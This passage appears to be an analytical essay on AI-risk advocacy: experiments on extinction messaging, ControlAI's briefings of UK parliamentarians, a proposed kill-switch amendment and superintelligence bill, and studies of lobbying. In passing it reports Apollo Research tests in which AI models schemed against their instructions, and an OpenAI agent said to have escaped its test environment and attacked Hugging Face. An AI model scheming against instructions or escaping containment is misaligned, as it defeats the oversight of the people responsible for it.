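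Politicians also pay attention to statistics. Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg tested which kinds of information interest elected and aspiring politicians. Statistics about a problem and evidence of public concern drew the most interest, ahead of news stories and rival parties' attention to the problem, according to Poliscidata's *Why Politicians Click*. This is consistent with the AI experiment, since a news story need not be a personal one. An advocate can also include both a personal story and a statistic in the same email.

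### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of the warnings argue that attention is limited, and that a vivid but speculative danger takes it away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Some add that this suits technology companies, which can agree that a future system might be terrible while they go on selling the present ones.

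Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this case in Scientific American in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of Nature agreed that year, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Even before the extinction statements of 2023, some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might draw attention from pressing issues. One of them said that being easy to talk about does not make a danger the greatest one.

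A House of Lords committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyber attacks, terrorist content and child sexual exploitation material, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which cites the Lords, argues that neither side of this debate adequately describes the harms AI may do in poorer countries. It asks whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy countries declare extinction the most important risk.

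Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across the headlines.

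Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If the critics are right about individuals, people who read about extinction should have given immediate harms lower ratings than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
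|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance. Six of the seven changes are positive, though only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero.

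The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the unadjusted P value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. That range excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. However, the experiments differed in that half of the second sample was British, and its participants each rated only one statement about a given type of outcome, while those in the third rated them all.

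The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On the ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points but not statistically significant (adjusted P = 0.25). These effects are small, and every group still rated immediate harms higher for capability and likelihood. Participants rated the impact of immediate and existential harms about equally, which is odd because existential harm could mean the end of humanity. They may have been expressing general worry more than comparing the outcomes.

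*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

Her caution is justified, because a survey respondent can be very worried about two risks at once, but a committee with one free afternoon can hold only one hearing, and a minister may have to choose which team of officials to expand. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this reply to Hoes and Gilardi. It accepts their result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that the result leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential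 plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

Public concern also reaches legislators imperfectly. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, ran a field experiment with American state legislators and found that most did not care to learn what the public thought. According to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), state legislators respond to both local constituents and national politicians when they set priorities, and politically engaged partisans in their state influence them more. Present harms may therefore not stay on the agenda even if the average survey respondent remains concerned about them.

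The record of American states so far gives little support to the argument that warnings of catastrophe distract legislators from AI's present harms. By mid-2026 the states had passed far more laws on companion chatbots and other present uses than on catastrophe. Critics could fairly answer that they would have passed more laws, or better ones, if nobody had mentioned extinction, and nobody can test this by comparing how legislatures would have spent their time without the warnings. The argument also applies better to Westminster or Washington, where a few officials handle AI policy and a summit can occupy them for months.

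### Which risks voters find persuasive

Talk of extinction may be a poor way to win support, even if it does no harm to other causes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared it with five other themes in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The survey covered 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

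The study used maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages drawn at random. The participant picked the most and the least compelling of the four, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Each person saw each message about three times, alongside different alternatives. The method prevents people from calling everything important, which the rating scales in the Zurich experiments allowed.

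Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The researchers charted relative scores, so the ranking does not show how many people would act.

Trippenbach and two of his three co-authors work for organisations with an interest in how the public sees AI. He and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, and Rowan Emslie is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Jai Bhambra, the third co-author, works for the agency Blue State. The paper names no funder for the survey. The four favour policies against catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. But they also argue that campaigns should lead with nearer harms, and the test supports that advice.

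Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth of six, so the abstract slightly overstates the result when it describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics. Three messages are also few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. The other two averaged zero, meaning that people chose them as most and least compelling about equally often. A better-written extinction message might or might not have moved existential risk up several places.

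Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style. On jobs and children, a direct description of the risk did better than an appeal to consensus or a vivid story that felt remote from people's lives, which is another reason to doubt that stories are always the best choice. The jobs theme did best, but people in the focus groups seldom saw their work as a political matter. They cared a great deal about it but often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

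A message that comes last in a forced ranking can still be useful. Someone who cares most about her children's safety may also care a lot about human survival, but the method records only which she ranked higher. The participants also only predicted which message would move them, and people are not very good at such predictions. The survey did not require anyone to sign a petition or call a legislator.

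Trippenbach and colleagues think that concern about everyday harms can still lead to protections against catastrophe. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, might produce safety testing before release, independent audits, whistleblower protection and clear liability, all of which would also be useful against more dangerous systems. They compare this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

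They admit that the plan could fail if legislators settled for age limits on chatbots and the public then lost interest. A chatbot law reduces the risk of catastrophe only if its duties also apply to the most capable models, and companies have good reason to keep those duties narrow.

Advocates can also lose credibility when they stress a risk other than the one they fear most. An advocate who mainly fears extinction but talks to parents about chatbots may be sincere about both. But if a journalist finds an internal plan to use one worry to advance the other, parents and legislators may conclude that he hid his real aim. ControlAI, by contrast, has kept the word "extinction" in its briefings, which makes its purpose plain from the start. This openness may count for more with an MP in a private meeting than with a voter who glances at an advertisement.

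### Competition, security and ethics

The 2021 email experiment also tested which issues to stress to legislators. Regardless of party, their offices engaged as much with emails about ethics as with emails about competition. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, because so much official discussion of AI was about innovation. Neither type of email mentioned extinction or loss of control, so the experiment gives no direct evidence on how legislators respond to warnings of catastrophe.

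Policymakers may show equal interest in emails about different issues without giving those issues equal weight in policy. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) examined federal policy documents and public statements and found that social and ethical questions received more attention than before. But policymakers often treated them superficially, as part of a larger concern with economic innovation and geopolitical competition. He also found that experts largely drove the agenda and that the public played no key role in directing attention to ethics.

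Presenting catastrophic risk as a matter of national competition may win legislators' attention, since they already care about that, but it may also lead them to a conclusion advocates don't want. A senator who fears that China will build superintelligence first could sensibly decide that American companies should move faster, with fewer rules. Advocates who want a slowdown then have to add that an uncontrolled system would endanger its makers too, which is a harder argument to make and brings them back to loss of control.

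A warning about misuse avoids some of this trouble. A legislator can support testing whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen without having any view on whether AI might one day resist human control. Governments also have agencies for weapons and terrorism, with budgets and expert staff. The messages about weapons of mass destruction did relatively well among Trump voters, which suggests that this frame could appeal to some conservatives, though the researchers suspect that global security fears at the time raised the scores. But misuse is only part of the danger, and an advocate who relies on this frame may get a law that doesn't address loss of control.

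The 2021 findings may also be out of date. Few state legislators had firm opinions about AI then. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which includes a survey of 129 state legislators, lists competing definitions of the problem as one thing that can divide the parties over a new issue.

### Alarm and restraint

How frightening a message sounds depends only partly on the danger it describes. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without giving a scenario or a probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book on the same danger *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

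Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that such a message can mobilise people. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and cling to their existing beliefs. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. Their evidence comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when the 2023 statement came out but stayed very low overall, and the Bletchley Park summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" surged, and those for "AI regulation" rose, after news coverage in August 2025 of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

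The researchers who apply terror management theory to AI risk acknowledge that nobody has tested it on AI directly, and the results of the Zurich experiments don't fit it well. People who read headlines about extinction came to think AI somewhat more capable of causing it, whereas the theory predicts that they would defensively dismiss the idea. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is also hard for the theory to explain, because the same researchers list it among the films that mobilised the public. They explain that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the main obstacle to warning people about AI is the lack of a familiar example, not the fear of death. If so, a serious AI accident would make warnings of extinction more persuasive than any change of wording would.

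Critics have used the same argument against alarm about much nearer harms. *Don't Panic Yet* describes fears that generative AI will swing elections as part of a recurring cycle of technology panics, and argues that they distract from more serious threats to democracy, such as keeping eligible people from voting. So an advocate who warns about a present harm instead of extinction can still be accused of scaremongering.

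None of these experiments compared a frightened and a calm description of the same AI risk, so advice about tone rests mainly on indirect evidence. Politicians say they want experts to stay within the evidence, which favours restraint in a briefing. Public campaigns have to compete for attention, so they are under more pressure to alarm. But the two audiences overlap, and a legislator who hears a careful estimate in a briefing may see the same organisation's advertisement that evening.

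## Advocacy groups that brief legislators one by one

ControlAI has run one of the best-documented campaigns of private briefings about catastrophic AI risk. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, and he thinks they will accept the sacrifices this requires only if decision-makers understand the danger. The group therefore tries to meet every legislator it can, explain the risk and ask for their public support. It started in Britain and now does similar work in Canada, Germany and the United States.

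Most published accounts of the campaign come from ControlAI or its allies. They are useful for learning how the briefings work, but they are weak evidence of how much the briefings achieve. Anyone can check some of the results in the parliamentary record.

### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. Leticia García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls that she first looked for members with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so she started writing to others who had shown none, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She kept writing to those who didn't reply because she thought success often depended on being at the top of the inbox on the right day. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask which colleague she should see next.

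By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone, according to her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. MPs made up 42% of the sample and peers 35%. The rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

A briefing takes about 45 minutes. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met in the first months were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of programs like ChatGPT. She hands each parliamentarian the one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, with its list of signatories, and waits while they read the names. Then she asks why the people building the technology would have signed it. She doesn't begin by claiming herself that AI could wipe out humanity, because she thinks a policy adviser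 lacks the authority to make that claim convincingly.

Citing expert signatories lends a campaign group credibility, since a warning from Geoffrey Hinton may be much stronger evidence than one from the group itself. Some parliamentarians object that company bosses exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees of AI companies were willing to forfeit shares worth millions of dollars. That is a reasonable answer, but a legislator can't learn from a list of signatories how many equally qualified people would have refused to sign.

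García Martínez keeps her points short and simple because a parliamentarian who can't repeat an argument will be reluctant to defend it in public. She explains that developers "grow" an AI system by training it on data instead of writing its instructions line by line, so they can't look inside it to see why it behaves as it does. Engineers must show that a bridge is safe before anyone drives over it, and she asks why AI should be different. She also describes experiments by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which AI models schemed against their instructions.

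Near the end of a briefing, García Martínez asks the parliamentarian to sign ControlAI's campaign statement. She treats the signature as the main test of the briefing, because parliamentarians are too polite to tell her she has wasted their time. ControlAI then encourages those who sign to speak publicly, and finally to use their powers in Parliament by asking questions, holding debates or proposing legislation. After one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do, she began raising these next steps earlier.

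The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because each early supporter took a position that hardly any colleague shared. The number then grew steadily to between 40 and 50. After that, García Martínez writes, supporters began to introduce their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange.

### What the signatories agreed to

The statement is three short paragraphs long. It begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

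A signatory doesn't have to believe that extinction is likely, because the statement mentions it only when reporting what others have said. Signing does commit them to a strong claim about security. The request for regulation is vague enough that either a licensing system or a law requiring safety tests would satisfy it. The Labour government had already promised rules of this kind in its manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking ministers to keep that promise, and a Conservative who signs can point out that they haven't.

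ControlAI showed a draft statement to several MPs and staffers before it had any supporters. They all said nobody would sign it if it contained the word "extinction". García Martínez admits she sometimes believed them, but the group kept the word because it was the one experts used. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

The advisers were wrong that nobody would sign, but they may have been right that the word puts people off. ControlAI did not offer a milder text to a comparable group, so the results cannot show how many people declined to sign because of the word, or whether others signed because it made the issue seem urgent. The results also do not contradict the American survey in which existential risk came last of six themes, because the survey's participants read a sentence or two, while these parliamentarians had most of an hour with someone who could answer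 their doubts.

ControlAI now asks for more than the statement does. On its website, it urges people to ask their MPs for legislation that prohibits the development of superintelligence. A prohibition would make companies stop, rather than let them continue under certain conditions as regulation would. García Martínez presents the change as a natural next step in the conversation once parliamentarians understood the problem. Some parliamentarians have since backed a prohibition. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, told the Lords in January 2026 that many of those in the room had called for one until someone knows how to control such a system.

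Others may not go that far, so the number of signatories cannot be taken as the number of parliamentarians who want a ban. In an interview for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, said success for her would be investment in Britain's own AI industry and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place".

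### Counting the signatures

The fullest count, for 5 May 2026, comes from two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI; one of them writes as lgonza. They report 125 signatories, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with about three policy advisers working on Parliament out of a staff of 9 to 15.

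About 48.5% of the parliamentarians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. A year earlier, García Martínez had put the figure at one in three. The later rate leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. If all 160 meetings had been with different people who were not yet supporters, that rate would have produced about 78 signatures, which leaves 47 to explain. lgonza estimates that the more than 10,000 emails constituents sent produced perhaps 5 to 10 signatures. Recommendations from colleagues may explain many of the rest.

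The conversion rate would probably fall if ControlAI met every parliamentarian, because those who agree to a 45-minute meeting about AI risk are likely to be more open to the message than those who delete the emailed invitation.

lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others to judge whether 125 is a lot. They consider the closest match to be Zero Hour, a small organisation that has been asking parliamentarians to back its Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. It had persuaded 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years. The comparison depends on when ControlAI's campaign started, and the sources give different dates. García Martínez writes that briefings began in September 2024 and became systematic in November, while lgonza counts 16 months from December.

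| Signatories counted | Period | Signatories per year |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, all 125 | 20 months, from September 2024 | 75 |
| ControlAI, the 93 at Westminster | 16 months | 70 |
| ControlAI, the 93 at Westminster | 20 months, from September 2024 | 56 |
| Zero Hour, 246 at Westminster | about 5.5 years | 45 |

ControlAI gained supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour overall. But all of Zero Hour's supporters sat at Westminster, so a fair comparison counts only ControlAI's 93 supporters there, which makes ControlAI between a quarter and a half faster. Zero Hour's figure is also an average over a long campaign, in which the most willing members had probably signed early. By lgonza's estimate, Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament, so it gained between 22 and 45 supporters a year per person, compared with ControlAI's 31.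 Zero Hour also had help from more than 75,000 registered supporters.

The two groups' requests also differ. Zero Hour asks parliamentarians to back a particular bill, which is a firmer commitment than a general promise to regulate. But ControlAI had a less familiar issue to explain, because few parliamentarians had heard of superintelligence in 2024, whereas Parliament had declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour existed.

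The People's Pledge, a campaign in the same comparison that wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, recruited MPs faster than either. It signed up 87 in about a year, compared with perhaps 47 in 16 months for ControlAI. It also had a sympathetic press and a public that already favoured a referendum, which the analysis rightly lists as advantages. These advantages suggest that the state of opinion matters at least as much as the method of briefing.

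The article discloses its two authors' conflict of interest. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI was able to comment on the draft. The article concludes that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. That conclusion needs evidence that signatures lead to laws, and the article says much remains to be seen on that point.

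Recruitment seems to have slowed in 2026. Miotti reported more than 110 supporters by January, or nearly eight a month since December 2024. At most 15 more signed in the three months to May, and at the end of July Ahmed still gave the total as "more than 125". García Martínez had written early in the year that the message was spreading "faster and faster". She could cite debates and questions in Parliament as evidence, but politicians were not signing up any faster. ControlAI may have turned its attention to legislation or run short of easy recruits.

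### Debates, an amendment and a bill

Two debates in the House of Lords followed in January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, according to Hansard (2026), the official record. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international agreement to prohibit it. In the second, on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, also thanked the group and asked about plans for an international moratorium.

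The speeches contain better evidence of ControlAI's influence than the thanks it received. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee said that modern AI systems are grown rather than built piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. Both points appear in García Martínez's 2025 guide as examples of memorable arguments. The peers could have found them elsewhere, but the guide was meant to give parliamentarians lines they could repeat.

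Other peers raised different concerns. In the first debate, Baroness Kidron talked about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, including a new defence contract with Palantir. Baroness Bennett, who was sceptical about claims of human-level AI, spoke about a power cut in Berlin and the risk of relying on digital systems.

Hansard (2026) records sharper disagreement on 29 January. Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford supported a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the Trump administration would obstruct it. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, had talked to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He wanted ministers to consider a law requiring companies to submit their models for safety testing. Lord Stevenson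 asked for an assurance that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

ControlAI helped bring its subject before the Lords, but its proposal met informed opposition there. These short debates end without a vote, so they do not show how many peers would have backed a moratorium.

The government's answers in this period were cautious. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that Baroness Lloyd of Effra wrote in November 2025 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that ministers must take the possibility seriously. When Lord Hunt raised the subject on 26 January, the government replied that people still disputed whether superintelligence was achievable, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July, when asked about AI legislation, a minister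 pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute and a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill".

Supporters in the Commons had also moved from making speeches to proposing legislation. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He had drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. It would also require the minister to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

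ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* stresses that the clause could become the first legal definition of superintelligence. The definition covers AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". It describes what such a system might do but gives officials no test to apply beforehand. Less capable systems can also cause emergencies, so even someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has reason to want the power to shut down a data centre. This may help to explain the amendment's cross-party support. But tabling an amendment takes little effort, and in May the Commons had yet to consider this one.

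Sobel went further on 8 September 2026, when he introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill's first purpose is to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence in the United Kingdom. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would also monitor and restrict the technologies that lead up to superintelligence, create criminal offences with fines or prison sentences, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told MPs that no company, government or individual knows how to keep such a system under human control.

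The bill is very unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, which an individual MP introduces rather than the government. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and ministers' support. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) says that MPs often propose them to raise awareness. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that on the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government said a ban was not the "right approach", although it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

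If the campaign led to a targeted measure, that would be a real achievement, but it is uncertain whether a measure will follow and whether the campaign would be its cause. In July, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which gave ministers a reason to act that was unrelated to the briefings. Sobel himself argued for the bill by saying that the country might not get many more early warnings. García Martínez also acknowledges outside help, particularly from the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate.

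### Backbenchers and ministers

ControlAI mostly briefs backbench MPs and peers, who can put pressure on a government but seldom write its laws, while technology companies go to ministers. lgonza and a co-author used official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025 to count 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry and about one with ControlAI. The department responsible for technology held 314 of the industry meetings, roughly five a week. In that department's AI meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings.

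These figures show who has access to ministers but not what the companies asked for, and a meeting about a new data centre may have had nothing to do with safety. Ministers also have good reasons to meet firms they hope will invest in Britain. The two authors concede that comparing one group's briefings of backbenchers with an industry's meetings with ministers isn't fair. But the gap suggests a limit to the campaign. A minister who hears from companies every day may find it easy to disappoint 47 MPs, especially if those MPs never have to vote on the matter.

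### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, an American 501(c)(4) organisation, tried a similar approach with more detailed demands, and ran out of money. It held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers in two years. It also ran eight briefings in Congress, which reached more than 150 staffers, and an event where researchers demonstrated dangerous uses of AI to officials and Representative Bill Foster.

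The centre wrote model legislation that would create a licensing system for the most advanced AI, with independent auditors, stricter liability and emergency powers for the government. Since Congress was unlikely to pass anything so ambitious, the centre also drafted smaller proposals for 2025 on cybersecurity, whistleblower protection and companies' planning for advanced models.

The centre's effect is hard to judge, and its own staff said they didn't really know what it was. Congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, one of which gave a safety office more power. The centre also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. These are modest results for 400 meetings, though changing the text of a bill is arguably closer to changing the law than getting a signature on a general statement. The centre also had no equivalent of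 ControlAI's running total to show donors.

The centre closed in 2025 when donors did not give it enough money to continue. Former staff accept part of the blame. It hired too fast, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. But staff also complained that donors set a higher standard for advocacy than for research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the centre, was an exception among the large funders of AI safety work.

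### Research or advocacy?

The centre's executive director took up this complaint in a series of essays under the name Mass_Driver. García Martínez cites the director's estimate that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, a ratio the director considered backwards. In his view, more papers will not change AI companies' bad incentives. He described congressional offices that didn't know the basics. People in five offices were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, and the director of one district office needed help to explain what a data centre is.

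García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money, though she puts less weight on the exact ratio. She argues that busy politicians will not search for technical papers, so someone has to bring them the conclusions. She also disputes that advocates merely repeat researchers' findings, since they have to answer hard questions on the spot. Some that parliamentarians asked her took ControlAI months to think through. Mass_Driver adds that Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024.

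Advocates estimate that lobbying and similar work receive less than 3% of the money spent on AI safety. The figure is very rough because many grants are private, and donors may be particularly quiet about political ones. One estimate put the share at 2.5% of about $800 million a year, or $20 million, but gave a range of 1% to 15%, and total spending might be from $400 million to $2 billion.

Funders have good reasons to be careful. A bad research project usually wastes only its own budget, whereas a clumsy campaign can make an issue partisan or help pass a weak law that lasts for decades. A poor briefing may also make a congressional office less willing to meet with the next group. American tax law also makes it hard for many foundations to give to groups that lobby without limit.

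Most of the people who say that advocacy needs more money are advocates seeking funding. They may still be right, and the researchers who benefit from the present arrangement have an interest too. But a ratio of three to one doesn't show whether advocacy needs more money. If legislators lack only a clear explanation of what researchers already know, another advocate is more useful than another researcher, but the reverse may be true if they would ask for a workable test of superintelligence and nobody has one. The vague definition in NC12 suggests that some of the research still needs to be done.

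### Does a briefing change what legislators do?

The case for advocacy also assumes that legislators respond to what advocates tell them. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested this assumption with four field experiments in one Southern and one Northeastern US state between 2016 and 2018. They worked with three lobbyists who were already pressing legislators about real proposals.

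The first experiment involved 81 members of the Southern state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. The researchers randomly assigned each legislator to be briefed by a citizen advocate, by a member of the legislature's own staff, or by neither. Each briefing covered four randomly chosen bills. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and knew its members well. The staffer worked for the veterans' caucus. Both gave the same policy information face to face, and the researchers recorded which bills the legislators cosponsored.

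The advocate met 22 of his 24 legislators, but his briefings produced no detectable increase in cosponsorship. The staffer's briefings raised it by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for the staffer having by chance drawn a disproportionate share of two popular bills. Without that adjustment, the difference was more than 10 points.

In the Northeastern state, a private college's lobbyist asked 210 legislators to post support on Twitter for two items in the state budget, student aid and building grants. Each legislator also received a one-page research report on one of the two items, which the researchers chose at random. They repeated the experiment the next year with 206 legislators, most of them the same people. That year, legislators publicly supported an item 2.4% of the time if they had never received the report on it, 3.2% if they had received it in one year and 1.2% if they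 had received it in both. These differences are too small to mean much.

In the fourth experiment, the president of a college trade association emailed a random selection of 196 legislators about student aid, asking them to post in support, and did not contact the control group. No one in either group posted in support.

Camp and his colleagues allow that lobbying may work in other circumstances. The proposals they studied were already largely finished, and a lobbyist may have more influence while someone is still drafting a bill. Legislators may also help in private without posting about it. The study cites two other experiments with mixed results. In one, calls from an interest group did not win legislators' support for its bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbyists who took legislative staff to dinner increased legislators' public support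 for an education item by 12 points, while the same lobbying in the capitol building had no effect.

The dinner result fits one of García Martínez's lessons. An MP once offered to get coffee at the start of a short meeting, and she declined because of the queue. Her colleague accepted, and told her afterwards that nobody wants to work with people who rush through their talking points and leave. Briefings may work partly because of good relationships, which is encouraging for advocates but less so for anyone who hopes legislators weigh only the evidence.

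ControlAI's results measure something different from those of the American lobbyists, so the two cannot be compared directly, even though ControlAI's look far better. Nearly half of the previously unsupportive parliamentarians it met signed its statement, and few of them would have done so if nobody had asked. But signing a new statement on an unfamiliar subject is easier than changing sides on a bill that colleagues and interest groups have already fought over. ControlAI could learn more about its effect on members by choosing at random whom to approach first, then comparing their questions, speeches and votes with those of members still waiting.

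The first American experiment is the more troubling one for advocates, because the citizen advocate had the good cause, personal contacts and time with the legislator that advocates usually ask for. The researchers suspect that legislators trusted the nonpartisan staffer more. That would fit the Canadian finding that officials rated the same text lower when it carried an advocacy group's name. But only one staffer and one advocate took part, so the difference may be partly due to those two people.

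## Research institutes, staff placed in government, and who pays for them

Research institutes can come closer than campaign groups to the role of the legislative staffer in the experiment on veterans' bills. They answer officials' questions in private, write text that officials can adapt, and take part in programs that place fellows in government offices. The public sees little of this work, so critics focus on who pays for it and what the donors want.

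### Studies, private advice and draft text

Officials commission some of the research they later rely on. RAND runs an analysis centre for the Department of Homeland Security, and in June 2022 the department gave RAND a contract, without competing bids, to draw up a research agenda on countering false information. Senator Ted Cruz lists this contract, among others, in a hostile letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. An institute with such a contract helps decide which questions a department will pay to answer.

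Private advice is harder to trace. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, emailed several people in a network of policy groups set up by the founder of eBay, sending them a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). A RAND spokesman confirmed the email and explained that the document was not yet final.

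The explanation is plausible because policy researchers often circulate drafts, but a plan that 40 staffers have read can influence a bill before any opponent knows it exists. Alstott then testified to a Senate subcommittee that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from him and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to a House committee and in the Washington Post. A legislator who saw all this might have thought several sources agreed, when most of it came from one institute.

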